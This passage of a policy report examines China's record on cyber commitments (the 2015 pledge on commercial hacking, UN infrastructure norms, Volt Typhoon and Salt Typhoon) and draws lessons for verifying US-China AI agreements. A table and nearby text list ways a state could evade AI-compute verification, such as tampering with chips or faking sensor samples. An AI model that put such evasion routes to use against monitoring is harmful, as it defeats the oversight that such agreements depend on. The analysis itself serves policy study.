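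Finally, the hackers may have become better at hiding. Greg Austin, an expert on Chinese cyber policy, thought they had moved from taking everything and sorting it later to choosing their targets. That would reduce the number of commercial thefts that anyone noticed, even if the hackers kept stealing valuable secrets. If concealment explains most of the fall in detected thefts, investigators should later find break-ins from those years that went undetected at the time. The charges of 2018 and 2021 show that they have found some.

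The most likely account combines these explanations. American pressure probably made commercial hacking less attractive just as Xi was losing patience with officers who did it for private gain, and the ministry's more careful hackers were less affected. According to an internal FireEye study that Porter describes, Chinese groups had hacked Western companies doing genetic research before the agreement, and this fell sharply afterwards, although genetic testing was a priority in China's five-year plan. This is only one company's unpublished count, but it suggests that the restraint went beyond disciplining officers, since China held back in a field where it still wanted the technology.

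### How the commitment broke down

The promise held up reasonably well for about two years. Chua notes that China recommitted to it after Donald Trump became president. But in November 2017, the Justice Department charged three men from a Guangzhou security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, an American maker of satellite-navigation equipment. Prosecutors said one of them had stolen files on a commercial Trimble product in January 2016, four months after the summit. They did not accuse the Chinese government, but researchers had already linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security and to a hacking group called APT3.

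Porter had mentioned that APT3 broke into a satellite technology company in early 2016, while arguing that the thefts still taking place involved defence or dual-use technology and so counted as tolerated spying. This may well be the same break-in. If so, a well-informed analyst and a prosecutor disagreed on whether the theft was the kind that China had promised to stop.

In August 2017 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into China's technology practices. According to a later USTR update, the office asked for consultations, and China's Ministry of Commerce replied by calling the investigation "irresponsible" and "not objective". Trump acted on the result in March 2018 with a memorandum (Federal Register, 2018) that states that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions" into American companies' networks and orders tariffs.

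The memorandum is weaker evidence of a breach than it looks. It says the intrusions served China's scientific, military and economic goals, whereas the 2015 promise banned only theft meant to help companies compete. The administration also wanted grounds for tariffs. A month earlier, the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment had reported that Chinese hacking was well below its volume before the agreement, and most of the hacking it described targeted defence contractors and technology suppliers.

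The strongest public accusation came in December 2018, when the Justice Department charged two men who it said worked with the Ministry of State Security's Tianjin bureau. They allegedly belonged to APT10, a group that broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach those firms. This method was close to the blind spot Porter had conceded, because a client might see nothing unusual in its own network. The deputy attorney general said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. Britain said it also broke China's promises to the United Kingdom and the G20.

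Only some of the charges from that period bear on compliance. In October 2018 the department accused ministry officers in Jiangsu of stealing jet-engine technology, but that operation had ended in May 2015, before the summit. Charges against officers in Hainan, published in July 2021, are more damaging because they describe hacking from 2011 to 2018 that included stealing information to help Chinese state-owned companies win contracts. None of these defendants has stood trial over the charges, so no court has tested the evidence. If the allegations are accurate, some officials continued commercial espionage after the 2015 commitment.

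China did not withdraw from the commitment. After the APT10 charges, its Foreign Ministry said the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. In November 2018 USTR complained, in a passage quoted by Tax Notes, that China "largely denied there were problems" with its technology policies. By then Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits.

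The commitment held well enough for American officials to praise it for about two years, but it had plainly failed by the end of 2018. China seems to have gone back to stealing commercial secrets, though with fewer and better-hidden operations than in 2013, when dozens of conspicuous break-ins were under way at once.

### Features that helped and features that failed

The commitment's narrow scope helped because China had to give up only one practice, which many of its own leaders may not have valued, and could keep the rest of its espionage. A ban on all hacking would have been much easier to break, and neither government would have meant it. But the narrow scope also made violations harder to identify, because whether a hack was banned depended on what the hackers intended. A monitor can see a break-in and sometimes the files taken, but can rarely see who receives them in Beijing.

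Leverage probably mattered more. In 2015 the sanctions were credible and China could avoid them by changing its behaviour. After 2017 this was no longer true. Asia Times reported that hacking was only one of four complaints behind the 2018 tariffs. The others concerned restrictions on foreign businesses in China and the buying of technology companies abroad. China could have stopped every commercial intrusion and still faced tariffs over the rest, so the tariffs gave it little reason to comply.

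Private companies did the monitoring, and did it better than many people had expected. They already had equipment inside thousands of victims' networks. Because hacking groups reuse tools and servers, analysts could recognise the same groups across victims. Porter argues that publishing the overall trend also protected the deal, because otherwise American politicians could have seized on any single ambiguous break-in as proof that China was cheating.

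But the cybersecurity companies had no formal role under the agreement. Nothing in writing specified whose data counted, how much hacking was acceptable or what would happen if hacking exceeded that level. Most of the leading firms were American, and China had dismissed Mandiant's 2013 exposure as irresponsible and unprofessional. Porter himself thought that companies should only inform governments, and that judging violations was a political decision. This worked while both presidents wanted the deal to succeed. Once relations worsened, there was no judge both sides accepted to decide whether China was cheating.

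### What to expect from a narrow AI commitment

China would probably sign a narrow AI pledge with the United States if it banned one practice, applied the same wording to both governments, required no admission of guilt and removed a threat that Beijing took seriously. A pledge not to steal model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, would fit these conditions best. The 2015 promise already covers such theft if the purpose is to help a Chinese company compete. A new pledge would improve on it only by banning the theft whatever the purpose. The United States might resist that, since its own intelligence agencies may want to look inside Chinese models.

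China's visible conduct would probably improve, with some of the improvement coming before the signing. Measurement of compliance should therefore begin well before the talks become public. I expect the better conduct would last two or three years, or less if Washington imposed the threatened penalties for unrelated reasons. The first violations would probably come from intelligence officers or contractors in ambiguous cases, and China would deny them but stay in the agreement.

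A promise about how companies train or test their models would be harder to monitor. Hacking victims can call a security company, but a dangerous training run inside a Chinese data centre leaves no outside victim to report it. However, if a Chinese developer releases a model for anyone to download, outside researchers can test it without Beijing's permission. A joint commitment not to release models that give substantial help with building biological weapons would therefore let independent testers do much of what FireEye did, and they could test American models too.

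## Compliance with the UN norms on critical infrastructure

In 2015, the year it promised Washington to stop commercial hacking, China also accepted the UN's 11 norms, several of which concern power grids, hospitals and telephone networks. It still endorses them. In May 2026 Wang listed the norms among the valuable results of nearly 30 years of UN talks. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) found no state on record as explicitly opposing them. China has told the OEWG how its laws carry out the norms on infrastructure.

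Over the same years, investigators have traced to China a series of break-ins at the kinds of organisation the norms are meant to protect. It is hard to say whether those break-ins breached the norms, because norm (f) is about damage and most of the hackers have not been shown to have caused any.

### Damage, espionage and pre-positioning

Norm (f) protects the operation of infrastructure but not the secrecy of its data. Shutting off a city's water in peacetime would clearly breach the norm, while copying the water company's emails would not. None of the 11 norms mentions espionage, and according to *Cyber Red Flags*, a study by the European think tank interface, states may largely accept political spying in peacetime.

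Pre-positioning falls between the two. An intruder who sits quietly in a power company's network has damaged nothing and may only want to read documents. But he could also cut the power, and the company can't fully trust its controls until it has removed him.

The 2021 guidance from the United Nations experts gives some support to a strict reading. It asks governments to review any of their activities that "may impact" another state's critical infrastructure, which would include planting access there, but asking for a review falls short of a ban. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a legal exercise about a blackout, leaves open whether states have any duty to leave infrastructure alone beyond the general rules on force, intervention and sovereignty. In early 2024 Anne Neuberger, then the top cyber official in the White House, asked for more clarity about where spying ends and preparing an attack begins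 (The Record, *Neuberger*).

All the intrusions described below would be violations under China's own 2021 paper on sovereignty if the Chinese state was behind them. The US standard is looser because it allows ordinary spying.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that had been breaking into infrastructure on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases. Bamber and Shelley (2026) note in *Major Cyber Incident* that Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

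In February 2024, American agencies went further, saying the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years and that their choice of targets did not fit espionage. War on the Rocks quotes the Five Eyes conclusion that the group wanted to enable "disruption or destruction of critical services" if tensions rose or a war broke out.

The best argument for this conclusion is that some of the victims had little worth stealing. One was the electricity and water department of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, where the hackers remained in the network for more than 300 days. Dragos, the security company that investigated, found that they had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. A saboteur would need that information, but it is hard to see why a conventional spy would want it.

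China publicly called the accusation disinformation. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports in 2024, claiming that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to protect their budgets and surveillance powers. The criminal explanation is weak because ransomware gangs make money by locking files and demanding payment, and these hackers stayed in networks for years without demanding a ransom.

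China's diplomats reportedly gave a different answer in private. American and Chinese officials met for half a day in Geneva in December 2024. According to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*, Wang Lei indicated that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous," but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* describes the Americans as startled, since Chinese officials had always blamed criminals or accused the United States.

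This is second-hand evidence from unnamed officials of one side, and nobody has published a transcript. But if the account is right, it matters for the norms, because a government that ties the intrusions to Taiwan is using them as a warning, not just for spying, which depends on secrecy. Hurel and Mott, in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, advise governments to work out when such operations might amount to a threat or use of force, which the UN Charter prohibits. China accepts that prohibition in principle but has resisted spelling out how the law on force applies in cyberspace.

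The newest evidence comes from *Silent Train* (2026), which the American telecommunications company Lumen published on 28 October after its researchers had followed Volt Typhoon for three years. In late 2023 American agencies disabled the network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its activity, but by then the group was already building another. Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy, rail and shipping companies, and its work helped to uncover at least four software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The targets clustered in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have large military bases and supporting networks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports from unnamed sources that the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

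The hackers used each chain of hijacked devices for a single break-in, often stayed for only hours or minutes, and erased the traces, according to *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026). Zetter points out that officials had spent years calling the group extremely sophisticated while offering little evidence. The new findings supply much of the missing evidence on methods and targets but are less decisive about purpose. Mike Horka, who wrote Lumen's study, told Zetter that the hackers had taken documents on military operations as well as passwords that would let them return. He thought the aim was "a combination of the two", meaning pre-positioning and espionage.

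Horka's view is probably right, and it makes the norm very hard to apply, because the same stolen password works for either purpose.

### Telecommunications, Singapore and SharePoint

Salt Typhoon is a separate group, which Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links to China's Ministry of State Security. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the group broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior American officials. T-Mobile caught its intruders early in 2024, and its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the infected machine's cable.

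The UN experts list telecommunications networks as an example of critical infrastructure, but Salt Typhoon did not interrupt phone service. War on the Rocks groups the campaign with the 2015 theft of American personnel files and Russia's SolarWinds operation, both of which were espionage on a huge scale. Salt Typhoon therefore probably did not breach norm (f), however much it harmed American security.

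In August 2026 a House committee also alleged that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and connections in the United States, and that one network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times replied that the claim lacked a factual basis and misunderstood how global communications work (Chen (2026), in *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). They have a point about routes, since internet traffic crosses many companies' networks. But the case against China does not depend on routes, because in August 2025 agencies from 13 countries had already named three Chinese companies that they said supplied the army and the ministry and took part in the hacking.

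The OEWG, chaired by Singapore's ambassador, adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. A week later a Singaporean minister, K. Shanmugam, announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. He did not name China, but Mandiant, which named the group, had already linked it to China, and The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda* described the attacker as "China-linked". The Chinese embassy rejected the link as a smear. In February 2026 Singapore said the group had got into parts of all four of the country's main telecommunications companies. The group had not interrupted service or, as far as investigators could tell, taken customers' data.

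In the UN talks that ended in July 2025, China sidelined proposals to hold states more accountable for malicious cyber operations, according to The Strategist. One of these, a draft paragraph suggesting that states are responsible for proxies operating from their territory, does not appear in the final report.

Proxies matter because several of these cases involve people outside the government. In July 2025 Microsoft reported that Chinese hackers were exploiting a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Wired-Gov's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* (2025) reports hundreds of victims, including the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Two of the groups Microsoft named worked for the Chinese state. A third, also based in China, used the flaw to install ransomware.

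China's Foreign Ministry replied that it opposes both hacking and smears against China in the name of cybersecurity. The two state groups were probably spying. The ransomware comes closer to what norm (f) forbids because it stops victims from working, but the norm would apply only if the state conducted or knowingly supported the attack, which Microsoft did not claim.

### Contractors

American prosecutors described a similar arrangement in August 2026, this time naming the employer. According to the Justice Department (2026), a state-sponsored group called QTFY worked for a technology company in Nanjing and built two hacking platforms, one of which helped Chinese hackers hide where their attacks came from. The FBI seized the web domains behind both. The listed victims include NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the Senate. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking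 operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court records also mention power companies.

Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* that the intruders went undetected for more than eight years. Beijing denied the American claims, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026). In October the Justice Department seized two more tools, which it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used to scan and sometimes break into infrastructure in the United States and abroad.

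Most of QTFY's named victims hold information that any foreign intelligence service would want. Norm (c), which asks states not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, is more relevant to contractors. The United States can't easily invoke it against spying it regards as normal. China says an unauthorised intrusion can be an internationally wrongful act, so it would have to investigate the Nanjing company if it applied its own view of the law.

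### China's accusations against the United States

China has made a detailed accusation of its own. In September 2022 the virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military and aerospace research. They described 41 hacking tools, many of which matched NSA software leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers, and showed that the attackers worked American office hours and took American holidays off. Western companies use the same kinds of clue to attribute attacks to Chinese groups. The accusation is plausible, but it describes espionage, which the norms do not forbid.

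In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for three people they named as NSA operatives and accused of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province, including energy, water and transport. The police published very little evidence that outsiders could examine.

The October 2025 accusation is the most serious because it closely resembles the American case against Volt Typhoon. China's Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the official time that Chinese banks, power grids and communications networks depend on. According to the ministry, the NSA began in 2022 by stealing data from employees' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. The ministry said the NSA then used 42 tools against the centre's internal networks and tried to reach the high-precision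 timing system to gain the ability to paralyse it later. China's computer emergency team published a technical analysis alongside the accusation. The US embassy neither confirmed nor denied the operation.

If the ministry is right, the NSA did in Xi'an what the United States accuses Volt Typhoon of doing in Littleton. No independent investigator has confirmed the Chinese account, though few would be able to. The timing centre also has obvious intelligence value, so the NSA could have had the same mix of motives that Horka sees in Volt Typhoon.

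Wang made a broader charge in May 2026, telling his Geneva audience that "a certain country" had openly claimed to have used cyber capabilities to damage others' critical infrastructure during regional conflicts, and had thereby broken the taboo on cyber warfare. He gave no details, but he was almost certainly talking about the United States. On 3 January 2026, after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Trump said that the lights of Caracas had largely gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". Trump did not say what the expertise was, but American officials later told reporters that it included a cyberattack.

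### How other major powers behave

The comparison below covers what governments have admitted, what prosecutors and officials have alleged, and what reporters have learned from officials. It is not complete.

| | Hidden access to others' infrastructure | Damage or shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| China | American utilities, transport and communications (Volt Typhoon) | Suspected in Mumbai's 2020 blackout, which India's power minister blamed on human error |
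| United States | Russia's power grid (New York Times, 2019); China's time service (Chinese allegation, 2025) | Iran's uranium centrifuges, with Israel, before the norms existed; Caracas's electricity, 2026 |
| Russia | American energy companies (US government, 2018) | Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016; the NotPetya malware, 2017; satellite internet in Europe, 2022 |

Russia first attacked the Ukrainian grid on 23 December 2015, the same day the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the norms.

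China has a better record than Russia or the United States on damage to critical infrastructure. The Caracas blackout fits the wording of norm (f) much more closely than anything in the public evidence on Volt Typhoon, because people lost their electricity. Washington would have a weak defence if it argued that the blackout was part of a military operation and that armed forces may sometimes lawfully cut an enemy's power. Whether an act breaches norm (f) depends on whether it is lawful, and many governments said the operation itself violated the UN Charter.

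The public evidence of hidden access to critical infrastructure is by far the most extensive against China, but it comes mainly from American agencies and companies, which rarely expose American operations. Peterson argues in *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure* that the major powers already tolerate some hidden access to one another's systems, and that in practice the norm allows whatever the victim is unwilling to escalate over. Trump came close to agreeing in June 2025, when he told a Fox News interviewer who had raised Chinese hacking that the United States does the same to China.

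So China's conduct mostly looks typical of a major power with a capable intelligence service, not unusually faithless. If every strong state plants access in its rivals' networks, then either norm (f) does not cover preparation or no one obeys it there, and the practice is weak evidence of whether China in particular keeps its word. An American negotiator should expect Washington to behave in much the same way under an equally vague promise, and Beijing will expect that too.

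China also deserves only limited credit for avoiding damage. The clearest cases of sabotage by Russia and the United States were part of a war or another armed confrontation, and China has not fought a war since it accepted the norms. If Volt Typhoon is meant for a conflict over Taiwan, as US officials believe, China always planned to hold back in peacetime.

### What the intrusions have cost China

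China has faced only minor consequences for this conduct. American authorities have disabled hijacked routers, seized domains and charged individuals who will probably never stand trial. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company over Salt Typhoon. But that December the Financial Times reported that, to protect a trade truce, the administration had shelved plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security. Singapore never publicly named China.

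China has also faced no consequences at the UN for the hacking, and it helped to shape the permanent forum that opened there in 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) urged him to raise with Xi the need to get Chinese hackers out of American infrastructure, and expected that Xi would not bring it up. A few weeks after Lumen published its findings, the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and talked about guardrails for AI.

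This is a much weaker response than in 2015, when Obama threatened sanctions in the weeks before a summit. The weaker response is understandable because Washington has many other interests in China and does the same kind of spying, and interface finds that the UN norms often lack the clarity and enforcement that a firm response would need.

### What to expect from voluntary AI commitments

China would probably observe a voluntary AI commitment, such as a pledge not to use frontier AI to attack civilian infrastructure, if a breach would cause obvious harm abroad in peacetime. If a Chinese AI system blacked out an American city, people would notice within minutes, and Beijing would have to fear retaliation in kind even if it denied responsibility. That fear is a better explanation of China's restraint so far than loyalty to norm (f).

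Preparations for an attack would be much harder to see. China could train a model to break into control systems, use it to collect unknown flaws and keep access to foreign utilities, and still reaffirm the pledge every year. Much of that work looks the same as defence or ordinary spying. In the cyber cases, outsiders took years to notice, and AI agents that erase their traces could delay detection further. Promises about safety at home would also be hard to check. If a Chinese developer skipped a promised safety test, foreign governments would probably learn of it only if the model was public or something went wrong.

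China would probably also choose the narrowest reading of any vague word, as would the United States. Negotiators can reduce this problem by banning observable actions instead of intentions. If both countries pledged to keep AI agents out of each other's water and power networks for any purpose, including spying, they would not have to argue over whether an intruder meant to spy or to sabotage. The pledge would also match what China says about sovereignty, so Beijing would find it awkward to refuse. The more likely obstacle is that neither country's intelligence services would want to give up their access.

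The penalty for a discovered breach of an AI agreement would probably be light. Judging by the cyber cases, the response would be a denunciation, some seized servers and sanctions on a contractor, and Washington might drop even those if it wanted a trade deal. A voluntary commitment on AI would work better if the parties agreed beforehand on what each would lose for breaking it, but China has resisted such clauses throughout the cyber talks.

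## Attribution and verification: what China lets others check

Governments can punish a broken promise only if they can show that somebody broke it. The 11 cyber norms give them no agreed way to do that, and China has objected for years to the methods other governments use. Compliance with an AI agreement may be easier to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power, and these are much harder to hide than code. China's arms control record is a better guide than its cyber record to whether it would let others check.

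### Why nobody checks the cyber norms

In July 2026, at the Global Mechanism's first plenary, Vanuatu's delegate asked what the norms require in practice and "how do we know they are being met?" The United Nations transcript contains several partial answers. The EU had published an overview of the laws and agencies its members use to carry out each norm. The Netherlands wanted other governments to report on themselves in the same way, and Portugal hoped for an eventual formal system of mutual accountability. Cuba went furthest, asking for a binding treaty with "permanent monitoring". It suggested starting from the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, which scores how well countries have prepared their own defences.

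These proposals would reveal what a government has done at home, but not what its hackers do abroad. Arms inspectors usually count objects, such as missiles or containers of nerve agent, but a hacking capability is mostly code and knowledge. A government could delete a tool in front of inspectors and keep a copy. Defenders also use many of the same tools to test their own networks, so finding one proves little.

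Inspecting a hacking tool can also make it useless, whereas a missile still works after inspection. The best hacking tools rely on flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and a rival who learns of a flaw can fix it.

No government, including the United States, has opened its cyber operations to foreign inspectors. China has therefore never had to refuse a serious proposal for cyber inspections. The cyber record instead shows how China reacts when others attribute cyber operations to it.

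### China's position on attribution

China usually dismisses accusations as lacking evidence and serving a political purpose. It has also asked to negotiate over attribution. In July 2025 Wang said the new UN forum should take up "attribution evidence" among its first issues. That October China's disarmament ambassador complained that disinformation about attribution "grows rampant" and asked for new rules on attribution (Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*).

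China's technical argument has some force. In May 2026 Wang warned that the anonymity of cyberspace and the variety of people operating in it could lead governments to misjudge one another, especially as AI shortens the time they have to respond. Hackers do plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that seemed to point to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers.

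Attribution seems to have slipped down China's list since then. In the July 2026 debate, China proposed new norms on AI's effect on cybersecurity, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains, but none on attribution. The position paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published that week doesn't mention it either, apart from a general request that countries view cybersecurity objectively. By then China had made several accusations against the NSA, and a strict rule on evidence would have applied to those too.

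One of the four proposals would make violations easier to identify by forbidding states to steal key data from another country's critical infrastructure, as well as forbidding them to damage it. An investigator who found a stolen file would no longer have to work out the thief's purpose, but would still have to identify the thief.

China doesn't say in any of these statements who should weigh the evidence. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a consortium of independent experts, without government members, that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. China would probably dislike such a body, because it distrusts non-governmental experts in the UN talks and because American companies hold much of the relevant data.

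An attribution body made up of governments would suit China better, but China's conduct on chemical weapons suggests it would object to that too. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let their inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. China opposed this and has since argued that the team set up to do it exceeds the convention's mandate.

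### The demand for evidence as a shield

Critics can argue that China asks for evidence because it knows it will never have to accept any. Accusers often cannot publish their best proof without exposing an informant or a tapped network. China has not said what standard of proof would satisfy it, and it accepts no outside judge of the evidence. It also answers detailed accusations much as it answers vague ones. When the US Justice Department charged five named Chinese army officers in 2014 and listed their victims, China said the charges were made up. China has also held its own accusations to a lower standard, as in the Harbin police case against the NSA.

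China's defenders can reply that the 2015 experts agreed that accusations "should be substantiated", and that Western governments resist any duty to substantiate theirs. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that a state need not publish the evidence behind an attribution. China also has reason to distrust confident accusations. In 1993 the United States said that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, with American advisers present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and Washington refused to apologise.

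The *Yinhe* affair makes China's distrust of American intelligence understandable, but it doesn't explain why China opposes independent investigators, who could clear it as the Saudi inspection did. A government that wanted evidence to settle these disputes would propose a procedure whose findings might go against it, and China has not. The shield argument is therefore mostly right, even if some Chinese officials sincerely believe China is being slandered.

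### How governments could check AI training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, sets out the most complete scheme for monitoring large-scale AI. The party being monitored would first declare which large groups of chips it owns and what it uses them for. The declaration would include the code, the data and the finished model. Inspectors could test this material on secured computers without taking a copy away.

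The inspectors then have to establish four things:

1. The declared training run is the one that actually took place.
2. The model, data and code comply with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
4. There are no large data centres that nobody declared.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole scheme is about as strong as the weakest one. The second check depends heavily on the rule. If the rule limits the amount of computation, inspectors only have to count operations. If it requires a model to be safe, they need tests that nobody yet knows how to make fully reliable. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites this statement in its review of treaty proposals.

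Baker and his co-authors describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle support all four checks.

| Layer | What it measures | Who measures | How a cheat could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own log of its work | The chip, running software the inspectors approved | Tamper with chips, exploit a supplier's hidden flaw, or use chips without the features |
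| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined | Compromise the device or disguise one job as another |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | Sensors, plus a trusted computer that repeats samples of the declared work | Fake the samples, or keep the illegal run within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Staff who report in confidence | Involve only a few loyal people |
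| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Inspectors | Coach staff to lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and communications | Each government's spies | Conceal the work; other governments cannot easily check the findings |

The first three layers need years of engineering. The researchers found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats could get round these layers until engineers have built and attacked working versions. The other three could start much sooner, but China would probably find them the hardest to accept.

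Whistleblowing to foreigners would be dangerous in China, where a 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the range of information that can count as espionage. Relying on foreign intelligence to verify an agreement contradicts China's principle of cyber sovereignty, which rules out electronic spying. The United States and the Soviet Union handled a similar problem in 1972 by promising not to interfere with each other's monitoring, mainly by satellite. An AI agreement might need governments to tolerate some spying on their data centres.

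Even the full scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so it might miss someone running a few copies of a dangerous model. Because better chips and algorithms make cheating easier every year, verification cannot keep a given capability out of everyone's hands forever. Baker and his co-authors see it as a way to monitor frontier AI while governments prepare defences.

### Mechanisms built into chips

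Chips that record their own activity offer inspectors the most detailed view. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could record what the chip does and sign the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Confidential Computing lets two parties combine their secrets for one agreed purpose, such as testing a model, without either seeing the other's. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that hackers could probably defeat current versions.

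A more ambitious design puts a separate processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last in a series of reports on this idea, explain that the extra processor could reliably report what the chip has done or block forbidden jobs. But a government would have to trust a device that might contain a rival's backdoor. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards.

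They suggest three ways to build trust. Governments could have experts examine an existing design, although companies rarely build commercial chips to resist an attacker as capable as a foreign state. They could design a new device together and make each side justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor and sealed case, with one case inside the other, so that the device works only when both processors agree. The last option costs more but needs the least trust, so it probably suits Washington and Beijing best.

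Somebody would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers and a close examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. The chance would be over 99 percent for 5,000 altered devices, but only about 10 percent for 100. Random checks therefore work well against a large illegal training run but badly against theft of a powerful model, which may take only one compromised device.

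China has already reacted with suspicion to verification mechanisms that come from the United States alone. In 2025 American lawmakers proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. A jointly designed device would address part of this objection, but American export controls make it hard for engineers from the two countries to collaborate on one.

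Joint research could begin before any agreement. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of AI safety by the risk that joint work would make dangerous AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a partner plant something harmful. Testing whether a model can help build weapons is risky, for example, because it involves secret knowledge about the weapons. The researchers judged verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable areas.

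Their main precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. It helped the two governments agree on how to monitor limits on testing. The risk is that a partner who helps build a detector learns what it cannot detect. But both partners learn this, and a detector that works only while nobody understands it would not stay useful for long anyway.

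### A limit on training runs, step by step

Suppose the United States and China adopted the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, which require approval for training runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or more and ban those above 10<sup>24</sup>. These limits are strict but not the strictest proposed, since Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to start regulating anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Now suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If each Nvidia H100 does about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly half its peak, 1,000 of them would finish in about 12 days.

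The company first has to declare the run and its location, chips, code and data. Telling the Chinese government would be easy, since developers already register their public chatbots with the internet regulator. Telling foreigners would be harder, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official permission, and Beijing would see model code as at least as sensitive. China would probably offer a summary from a ministry instead. In the cyber talks, it has been more willing to describe its own laws than to let others comment on them.

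The inspectors then have to account for the chips. At the speed assumed above, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites would need about four years to reach the banned level, but only two weeks to reach the level that requires approval. The rule therefore protects the ban much better than it protects the approval system.

China would resist chip accounting. A full count would show the United States how far behind China is, and might include Nvidia chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Monitoring new chips would mean placing foreigners in Chinese factories. China also regards American control of supply chains as a form of domination, as its cyber record shows, and a chip registry could be used the same way.

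Offering China better chips in exchange for verification might overcome this resistance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the United States could sell more chips abroad if it could check how buyers used them. Better chips are one of the few things the United States could offer that China clearly wants.

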